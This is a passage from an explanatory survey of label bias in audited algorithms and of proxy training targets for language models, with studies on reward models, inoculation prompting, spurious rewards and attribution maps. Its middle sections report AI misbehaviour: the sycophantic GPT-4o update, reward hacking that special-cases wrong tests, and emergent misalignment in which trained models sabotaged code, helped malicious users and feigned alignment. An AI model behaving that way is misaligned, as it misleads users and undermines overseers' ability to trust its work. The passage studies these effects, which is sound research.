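4. **Prevent.** A permanent team documents each algorithm, repeats the audits and handles reports of problems.

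Writing the construct and the label side by side can reveal a problem before anyone analyses data. The table below shows examples from the playbook. The last column gives reasons to suspect bias, but an auditor would still have to confirm that the bias exists.

| Purpose | Target construct | Label or score in use | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling clinic visits | Missing an appointment by choice | Any missed appointment | Some patients have no way to get there |
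| Offering preventive care | Onset of a disease | A billing code for the disease | Coding varies with doctors, hospitals and insurance |
| Grading arthritis of the knee | Severity of the arthritis | Severity a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |
| Planning discharge from hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | The same disability has a larger effect on people with low incomes |

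To test an algorithm, the auditor ranks people by score and divides them into bands, such as percentiles. For each group, the auditor then plots the average of the best available measure of the construct in each band. If the groups' lines differ, people with the same score have different needs, on average, depending on their group. The auditor can also compare the groups statistically at the cut-off the organisation uses for decisions.

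The right comparison depends on the decision. Nearly every US emergency department sorts patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a set of rules that combines a nurse's judgement with the resources a patient will probably use. A quick examination uses few resources, but missing a critical condition can be fatal, so the playbook team looked at how many critical cases the index missed. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and the team used diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes to find those conditions in the records. The index identified critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. The index was not trained on labels, but its use of expected resources as a stand-in for urgency created the same kind of problem.

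### Testing what a score predicts best

The playbook's chart requires a reasonably good measure of the target construct. Coston's test requires only one or more permissible proxies, which are imperfect but acceptable measures of the construct, and an impermissible proxy, which the model should not be predicting. For a law school, first-year grades might be a permissible proxy for success, and an applicant's race an impermissible one.

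Discriminant validity is a term from psychological testing, meaning that a measure does not capture something it isn't supposed to. Coston gives it a concrete form called loss discriminance:

average loss on the impermissible proxy > average loss on permissible proxy j, for every j

The condition requires a score to predict every permissible proxy better than it predicts race. The score can still be related to race, since forbidding any relation would be too strict if race correlates with the real outcome.

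The score comes from a fixed model, which the auditor doesn't retrain. With several permissible proxies, the test works as follows:

1. Using a separate part of the data, the auditor fits a curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This is called Platt scaling.
2. For each person, the auditor calculates the loss on every outcome and ranks the losses from lowest to highest.
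3. The auditor averages the rank of the impermissible proxy over all the people. With three permissible proxies, the average would be 2.5 if the four outcomes were interchangeable.
4. The auditor shuffles the losses within each person many times, to see how often chance alone gives an average rank as high as the observed one.

If this rarely happens by chance, the result is "discriminant", which counts as evidence that the score predicts the permissible proxies better. Coston sets the test so that, if the outcomes are interchangeable, this result appears by mistake at most 5% of the time. The other result, "indiscriminant", is inconclusive, because the model may have the problem or the sample may be too small to rule it out. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the result persists, reconsidering the label and whether the task suits prediction.

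Because the test averages ranks, its standard for "discriminant" is slightly weaker than the definition. If the impermissible proxy ranked third out of four for every person, its average rank of 3 would pass the test, even though the model would predict one permissible proxy worse than the impermissible one.

#### The law school result

Coston applied the test to existing data on US law students. No school used the models. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model rather than a neural network, used test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam.

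The test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. Gender was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%, while race, recorded only as white or non-white, was the best-predicted for 91%. Coston also tested a model trained to hide race from a second network. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, compared with 0.39 for the logistic regression, but it did not pass the test for race either.

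The ranking for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the students were white. After Platt scaling, a score with no information about race would give each student a 93% probability of being white, for an average log loss of 0.25. A score with no information about first-year grades would give each student a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. Race would therefore look easier to predict than grades even if the model had learned nothing about it. Coston uses the scaling to make the losses comparable, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The scaling also determined the outcome, since both models appeared to pass for race without it.

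The AUC is better evidence because it does not depend on how common each class is. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For the logistic regression, the AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model was trained on. The scores therefore separate students by race better than by grades, which the rank test alone could not have shown. The dataset is missing some records, particularly for non-white applicants.

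#### The criminal-justice result

Coston also applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, using data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was rearrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. Age may be a legitimate input, but a score that only identified young people would add little information beyond their age.

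The test did not establish discriminant validity for either age or race. Race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 against 0.025. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Young defendants were a minority, so the unequal class sizes probably affected the result for age here too.

If COMPAS had passed the test, that would have shown only that it predicted rearrest better than age or race. It could still have measured reoffending badly, because arrests are an imperfect record of offences. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in custody, although courts would use such a score when deciding whether to release them. Coston chose the example partly to illustrate these limits, and stresses that passing the test does not make a system valid or fair.

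### Restricting the inputs with a rubric

When the only labels available are biased, leaving out certain inputs can bring a model's predictions closer to the true outcome, as the earlier calculations on rearrest and health costs showed. The playbook advises auditors to concentrate on the label because a model trained on a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it receives, but that is too strong as a general rule. The calculations did not show how to choose which inputs to leave out. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) proposes using only features that experts consider relevant to the decision.

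They tested the idea on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth and created biased labels by raising each man's score and lowering each woman's by random amounts averaging b points, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5.

The first set of models used ordinary text embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a document. Isley and colleagues left out explicit demographic data, but another model could still identify an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the documents only lowered the AUC to 81.2%.

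To measure bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application and compared the predicted scores. Their theory gives the average difference, male minus female, as

−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

The factor 2b is the average gap that the researchers added to the labels. The factor 0.912 is the increase in the estimated probability that the applicant was male when the female version of an application was replaced with the male version. With b = 1, the male version should score 1.15 points higher than the female version, and the measured differences closely matched the theory. Among the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the share of women fell almost to zero at b = 2.5. This group's average true score also fell, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women.

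The −0.67 means that with unbiased labels the model slightly favoured women. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute for them. The bias disappeared when they added features that captured past academic performance better. Missing information could also explain the Amazon case, which is usually blamed on prejudiced hiring decisions. When a model penalises a word such as "women's", the penalty alone isn't enough to tell whether the labels are biased or the inputs omit something relevant.

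For the alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to define 396 measures:

- 335 of academic performance, such as grades in particular courses
- 39 of the recommendation letters
- 14 of the essays
- 8 of work history

Language models then scored every application on each measure. Predictions from these rubric embeddings showed almost no difference between the male and female versions at any value of b. Selecting applicants by these predictions also produced the most gender-balanced and best qualified groups of all the methods tested. Another method averaged the predictions for the two versions of each application. It removed the measured bias but selected weaker applicants and fewer women, because it also removed the small advantage that had compensated for women's missing qualifications.

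Models with ordinary embeddings predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric models did, but predicted the true scores less accurately. A developer with only the biased labels would therefore have chosen the wrong model.

The experiment favoured the rubric in some ways. The measures came from the same admissions process that produced the "true" scores, and the added bias depended only on gender. Real prejudice could instead lower the value officers place on particular achievements. If past officers undervalued public service because more women did it, a rubric model could learn to undervalue it too. The method also excludes group membership in cases where it might be useful, such as some medical predictions. Isley and colleagues tested the method on past applications and did not use it to admit anyone.

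### The need for a second outcome

All of these audits compare the model's scores with something other than the label it was trained on. The hospital study used diagnoses and blood tests, the law school study used later grades and bar results, and the rubric experiment used the original scores, before the researchers altered them. Nobody has a comparable record of crimes that led to no arrest, or of how rejected job applicants would have performed. In those cases an auditor can compare proxies with one another, but can't measure how far any of them is from the construct.

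Comparing outcomes also does not show how a model reaches its score. The health-cost algorithm did not receive patients' race, but past costs, procedures and type of insurance could all have carried information about the racial gap in spending. Comparing how ill patients were at equal scores would give the same result whichever of these inputs the algorithm relied on. Training on a new label shows that the label matters, but not which features are involved. Editing applications, as Isley and colleagues did, can show that signs of gender change a score, but finding the features inside a model that carry the effect requires access to its activations, as it does for shortcuts in medical images.

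## Experiments on the training targets of language models

The training targets of language models are also proxies, whether they are people's choices between responses or a program's check of the final answer. Researchers test these targets by changing the reward, or by changing the prompt while keeping the response the same, and then measuring how the trained model behaves.

### From choices to a reward

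Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt. A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the rewards r of responses A and B into the probability that a person chooses A:

P(A chosen) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

When two responses, A and B, have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1 and to 88% when it is higher by 2. Training applies log loss to people's choices, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of people who choose A. The reward therefore measures how often people choose a response, whatever their reasons.

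Suppose a user holds a mistaken belief, and the model is equally likely to correct it or agree with it. If 60% of raters choose the agreeable answer, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Developers then train the model to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities. The ideal solution to this trade-off is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the starting probability of response y, π(y) is the new one and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, the agreeable answer becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as the correction, so the model agrees 98% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers would only have reproduced the raters' 60%. DPO has the same ideal solution, so it can amplify a preference in the same way. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a slight preference among raters can still become a firm habit.

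Length can have a similar effect. Longer answers are often more thorough, so a reward model can predict many choices correctly by favouring length, and a language model can then score higher by padding its answers. *RRM* (2024) attributes such problems to reward-model training in general, which does not separate how well a response answers its prompt from features unrelated to the prompt. Adding constructed pairs to the training data made the reward model more accurate and improved the language models trained with that reward model.

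Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used one reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences and trained other reward models on its choices. The researchers then sampled several responses to a prompt and kept the one that a trained model ranked highest. In some cases, sampling more responses first raised the true reward and then lowered it, and in others it fell from the start. The true reward could fall even when every training choice was correct, and wrong choices and smaller training sets made the problem worse.

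### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

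OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains updates to ChatGPT's models. Reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

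A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can change which answer training favors. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user feedback. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer scores 0.13 higher overall. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the agreeable answer scores 0.01 higher, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

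Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward, so the trial could not reveal that people were approving of the wrong thing. Routine accuracy checks had the same limitation in the health-cost case.

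OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. It suspects that several other changes contributed, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The episode is good evidence that a developer can miss sycophancy when users approve of the model's answers, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from that feedback.

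### A habit traced to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a later case, in which the company compared the reward scores directly. Its models were increasingly using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit was concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs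 that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Developers had applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. OpenAI thinks later training spread the behavior further. Some of the model's outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of the creatures. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did.

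Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but retiring it also removed the instructions, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Comparing outputs for the same task gives stronger evidence, although the 76.2% figure shows only the direction of the preference, not its size. A full test would require retraining the same model without the reward, which OpenAI doesn't report doing. The harmless subject also made the habit easier to find, because mentions could be counted by searching for one word, whereas excessive agreement has no such marker.

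### The same code, with and without a reason

The effects of the Nerdy reward spread beyond the instructions it came with. Researchers have studied this kind of spread by keeping the trained response the same and changing its context. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on coding requests paired with responses that contained undisclosed security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

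Two control datasets did not have this effect. One contained secure code. The other contained code as insecure as that in the original dataset, but the user had requested it for an educational purpose. The insecure code alone therefore cannot account for the broad misbehaviour, which also depended on whether the prompt gave a reason for writing it.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1. They asked each model eight open questions 100 times and had another model rate every answer for alignment from 0 to 100. They discarded incoherent answers and counted answers rated below 50 as misaligned. Training on examples of reward hacking also caused broad misalignment. So did training on a new dataset with no harmful content, which paired questions about taste with odd answers, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, though training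 on popular tastes did not have this effect.

### Requesting the unwanted trait in training

Tan and colleagues see the educational request as one case of a general method they call inoculation prompting. The trainer adds an instruction that requests the unwanted trait but leaves the responses unchanged, and testers later use the model without that instruction.

In the simplest test, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to mathematics problems that had been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the instruction was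 added to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

For emergent misalignment, the researchers used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three datasets, although the models still gave them very rarely. The models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The meaning of the instruction mattered, since one that described code with subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the errors did not.

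A second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), studied the same method in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested it on smaller open models with four kinds of flawed training data. They also measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and correlated this with how well the instruction worked as an inoculation.

| Model | Training data | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
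|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral | Code that passes only the visible test | Reward hacking | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews in which those mentioning ambience always have high scores | Scoring by ambience | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B | Mathematics problems in which the user's answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Persuasive but toxic replies from an internet forum | Harassment | 0.69 |

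Most inoculation prompts reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings, and instructions on unrelated subjects did much worse. The review and mathematics data contain planted shortcuts like those in Waterbirds. Every label in the mathematics data is correct, but a model can fit the examples equally well by agreeing with the user or by working out the answer. For the reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut without changing the labels, though the trainer had to know the shortcut to describe it.

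### Where inoculation fails

Small changes in wording can undo the effect. For the mathematics data, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". When Wichers and colleagues used data without the unwanted behaviour, they found no significant loss of performance on the tasks themselves, but the model trained on forum replies became worse at following instructions.

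The inoculated trait can remain in the model. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still become broadly misaligned when given a system prompt about the security of its code, even though that prompt was not used in training. Models trained on the educational code behaved similarly, so that control may partly hide the misalignment instead of preventing it. A tester who uses only neutral prompts would miss this misalignment.

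The method also depends on finding an instruction that brings out the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to do this for several datasets that cause emergent misalignment, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one instruction, and the most effective one told the model to play a villainous adviser. They also constructed traits that instructions could hardly bring out.

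### Correct outcomes that increased reward hacking

If a training instruction can account for bad behaviour and limit its spread, removing such an instruction might do the opposite. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested this with data in which every final answer was honest:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with several tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which they counted as a hack.
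2. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means. It hacked 28% of the time.
3. They sampled ten attempts per problem and selected honest ones. After checking by hand and removing two or three hacks that an automatic judge had missed, they had 146 examples.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples, either with the original system prompt or without it.

Training with the original prompt reduced hacking on new problems of the same kind, while training without it increased hacking significantly above the starting rate. The labels were equally correct in both runs, but the examples also included the model's reasoning before each answer. Half of these reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. Training without the prompt taught the model to think about passing tests even when it wasn't instructed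 to.

Part of this could be subliminal learning, since the student started from the same model that wrote the examples. To check this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o and decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. But in every model, leaving out the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so the effect is not purely subliminal. The researchers did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test of their explanation. They tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

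Imperfect data are a more ordinary cause of hacking. *Countdown-Code* gives a model an arithmetic puzzle and access to the program that tests its answer, so researchers can compare passing the test with solving the puzzle. Models could learn to hack from fine-tuning data in which as little as 1% of the examples contained a hack. Not every model learns to exploit a weak checker. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty reward programs, notes that a model must produce a hack by chance before training can reinforce it. Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

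In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that cheating learned in reinforcement learning can also lead to other misbehaviour. They taught a model ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments from the company's production training. The model learned to cheat, but it also sabotaged code, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned, although it had not been rewarded for these other behaviours. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts improved its chat answers, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This result extends inoculation to reinforcement learning, which Tan and colleagues had not tested. Because the researchers deliberately taught the model how to cheat, the study shows that such a spread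 is possible in realistic training but not how often it happens.

### Why the context matters

Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts the model's persona, the helpful character that earlier training gave it. A helpful assistant rarely writes insecure code without warning, so the model can lower its loss on all the examples at once by becoming less helpful in general. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same responses are likely without a change of persona. Training on them then pushes the model less, because under log loss the push from a token of probability p is proportional to 1 − p, a factor of 0.95 for a token that the model considered 5% likely and 0.1 for one that the prompt had already made 90% likely.

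Another way to describe the effect is in terms of what an example implies about its author. Suppose 1% of assistants are malicious, and that malicious ones write insecure code 90% of the time and benign ones 5%. After seeing one insecure response to an ordinary request, the probability that its author is malicious rises to

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.15

If a teacher asked for insecure code and both kinds of assistant would supply it 90% of the time, the probability stays at 1%. A model that has learned to predict text by many authors may have learned similar associations, although training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly.

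The two accounts overlap, and both fit the teaching control. An innocent motive can't be essential, however, because "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also prevents the spread, and it implies a malicious one. The prompts that work all seem to account for the response. A further experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this. They first trained a Qwen model to write Spanish whenever the system prompt was "You are Bob", and that prompt then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.

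Some results don't fit the idea that an instruction works only by making the response more likely. The instructions that Wichers and colleagues gave to Qwen 2 brought out no hacking before training, but they still reduced the hacking the model learned. The model may have learned the link between instruction and response during training. General damage to earlier safety training might also explain emergent misalignment, but that explanation would have to account for why the teaching data did no comparable damage.

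An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by using prompts that make the insecure code equally likely but imply different motives. If only the surprise matters, misalignment should spread equally after each prompt. If the model also learns from the author's apparent motive, malicious motives should cause more spread than innocent ones. If the persona account is correct, reversing a single shift in the network's activations should reduce the various kinds of misbehaviour together.

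### Random and wrong rewards

Azarbal and colleagues kept the outcomes correct and got worse behaviour. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, made the reward meaningless and got better mathematics scores. They trained models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt i gets an advantage:

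Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Shao and colleagues tried several other rewards in place of the usual reward for correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with an accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and the table shows how much its accuracy rose with each reward.

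| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from the random and wrong rewards, or became worse. On the AIME 2025 competition, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards improved accuracy clearly more than the other rewards, which changed it by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

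Rewarding wrong answers still provides some information, because many of them were close to the right ones, so training on them could reinforce mostly correct reasoning. Rewards assigned by coin toss provide none, even though most attempts were correct, because the rewarded and penalised attempts were both mostly correct and the advantages average out to zero.

Part of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65.0% of answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues tested whether the code caused the improvement by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised the model's accuracy by 15.0 points but lowered that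 of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. When they rewarded the required format only in answers without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. Under the same restriction, rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH-500, so code does not explain the whole gain.

### Competing explanations for the random-reward gains

Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO favours habits that are already common because it limits, or clips, how far one round of training can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the method ignores further upward pushes, while downward pushes continue. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, so clipping doesn't block its upward pushes. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as its main explanation. In the original tests, runs without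 clipping did not improve consistently, though some improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are, and that stronger models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers are rewarded by accident.

A third possibility is that the model saw the test problems during pretraining, which is called contamination. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found gains for Qwen but not for Llama. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The study also found that the official chat format lowers the Qwen base models' accuracy, so part of the measured improvement may just be recovery from a poor starting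 prompt. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that meaningless rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

If the gains came from contamination, they should vanish on problems the model can't have seen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used saved versions of an OLMo model from different points in its training. P1 comes from the end of the first stage of pretraining, and P2 from shortly after the start of the next stage, which uses more task-focused data. They trained both on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards.

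| Who wrote the attempts | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P1 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| P1 | P2 | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| P2 | P1 | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| P2 | P2 | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

P2 gained more from identical attempts and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident can't fully explain the difference. Mao and colleagues conclude that P2 already had unused skills, which even random training could bring out. They also replaced the problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%, but when they removed it, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

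The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. The average gain was 4.5 points and the best result was 80%, so most runs did little or made the model worse. A developer would also need correct answers to pick the best run, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out. Testing on new problems rules out memorised answers as the explanation, but not practice on similar exercises in the second stage of pretraining. Researchers could test whether the gain comes from that practice or from a more general skill by removing such exercises from the second stage, training again and comparing the average gain over all runs.

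## Reading a network's internals: attribution maps, probes and concept vectors

Auditors with white-box access can look inside a network for the features that shape its outputs. Some tools trace an output back to the parts of the input that contributed to it, others read human-named concepts from the activations, and others split the activations into features that nobody has named in advance. Researchers have tested many of these tools on medical images, where shortcuts are common and even specialists may be unable to see them.

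### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, it usually takes the form of a heatmap. One way to compute it is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the pixels:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to unit j's activation. If unit j has a relevance of 0.6 and received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get 0.45 and 0.15. The pixel scores add up to the network's output.

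In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For some horse pictures, one classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner instead of the horse. The corner contained a source tag, a small line of text on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

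The classifier in this well-known example was a Fisher vector model, an older method based on statistics of small image patches, rather than a neural network. A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly changed its output.

The neural network had a different shortcut, which the researchers found with a method they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

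1. They computed a map for every image of a class.
2. They shrank the maps to the same small size.
3. They clustered the maps by similarity.
4. They used the eigenvalues from the clustering to find well-separated groups.
5. They inspected those groups by eye.

The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of non-square ones. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected individual maps. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

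### Shortcuts the auditor doesn't suspect

The tag and the padding were visible once someone looked in the right place. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether attribution maps would reveal a spurious cue to an auditor who did not already suspect it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images.

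The researchers checked whether a model relied on the signal by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. This moved more than 85% of the images to the signal's class in models they counted as relying on it, and fewer than 10% in normal models.

They then used a measure of visual similarity to compare maps, treating scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged dog photographs resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

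| Attribution method | Model that relied on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the model did not use it as when it did. The difference was larger for the hand X-rays (0.65–0.81 against 0.46–0.61), but even there a highlighted tag would be weak evidence that the model used it.

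An auditor who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. For untagged hand X-rays, the maps from the two kinds of model had a similarity of 0.35–0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. On their scale, values below 0.4 mean the maps differed, but an auditor would not usually have a normal model to compare against, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag. With the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

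They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models with a shortcut, participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave a median of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps made these participants less confident in the faulty model but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who had been warned, the median with SmoothGrad was still 3.

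*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts after all. It also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. Finding a measurable difference between two models is easier than noticing a fault in one, so both papers could be right.

### Comparing maps across a dataset

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, while clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR for such cases. The auditor has to name an attribute that might be involved, such as sex, but doesn't need to know what it looks like in the image. OSCAR compares three networks:

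- the test model, which is the one under audit
- a balanced model, trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is roughly unrelated to the label
- an attribute model, trained to predict the attribute itself

For each network, OSCAR divides the attribution maps into regions, ranks the regions within each image by their average score, and takes each region's median rank over the test images. It then asks whether the test model's ranking resembles the attribute model's by more than their shared resemblance to the balanced model would explain. The measure is a partial correlation:

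ρ = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

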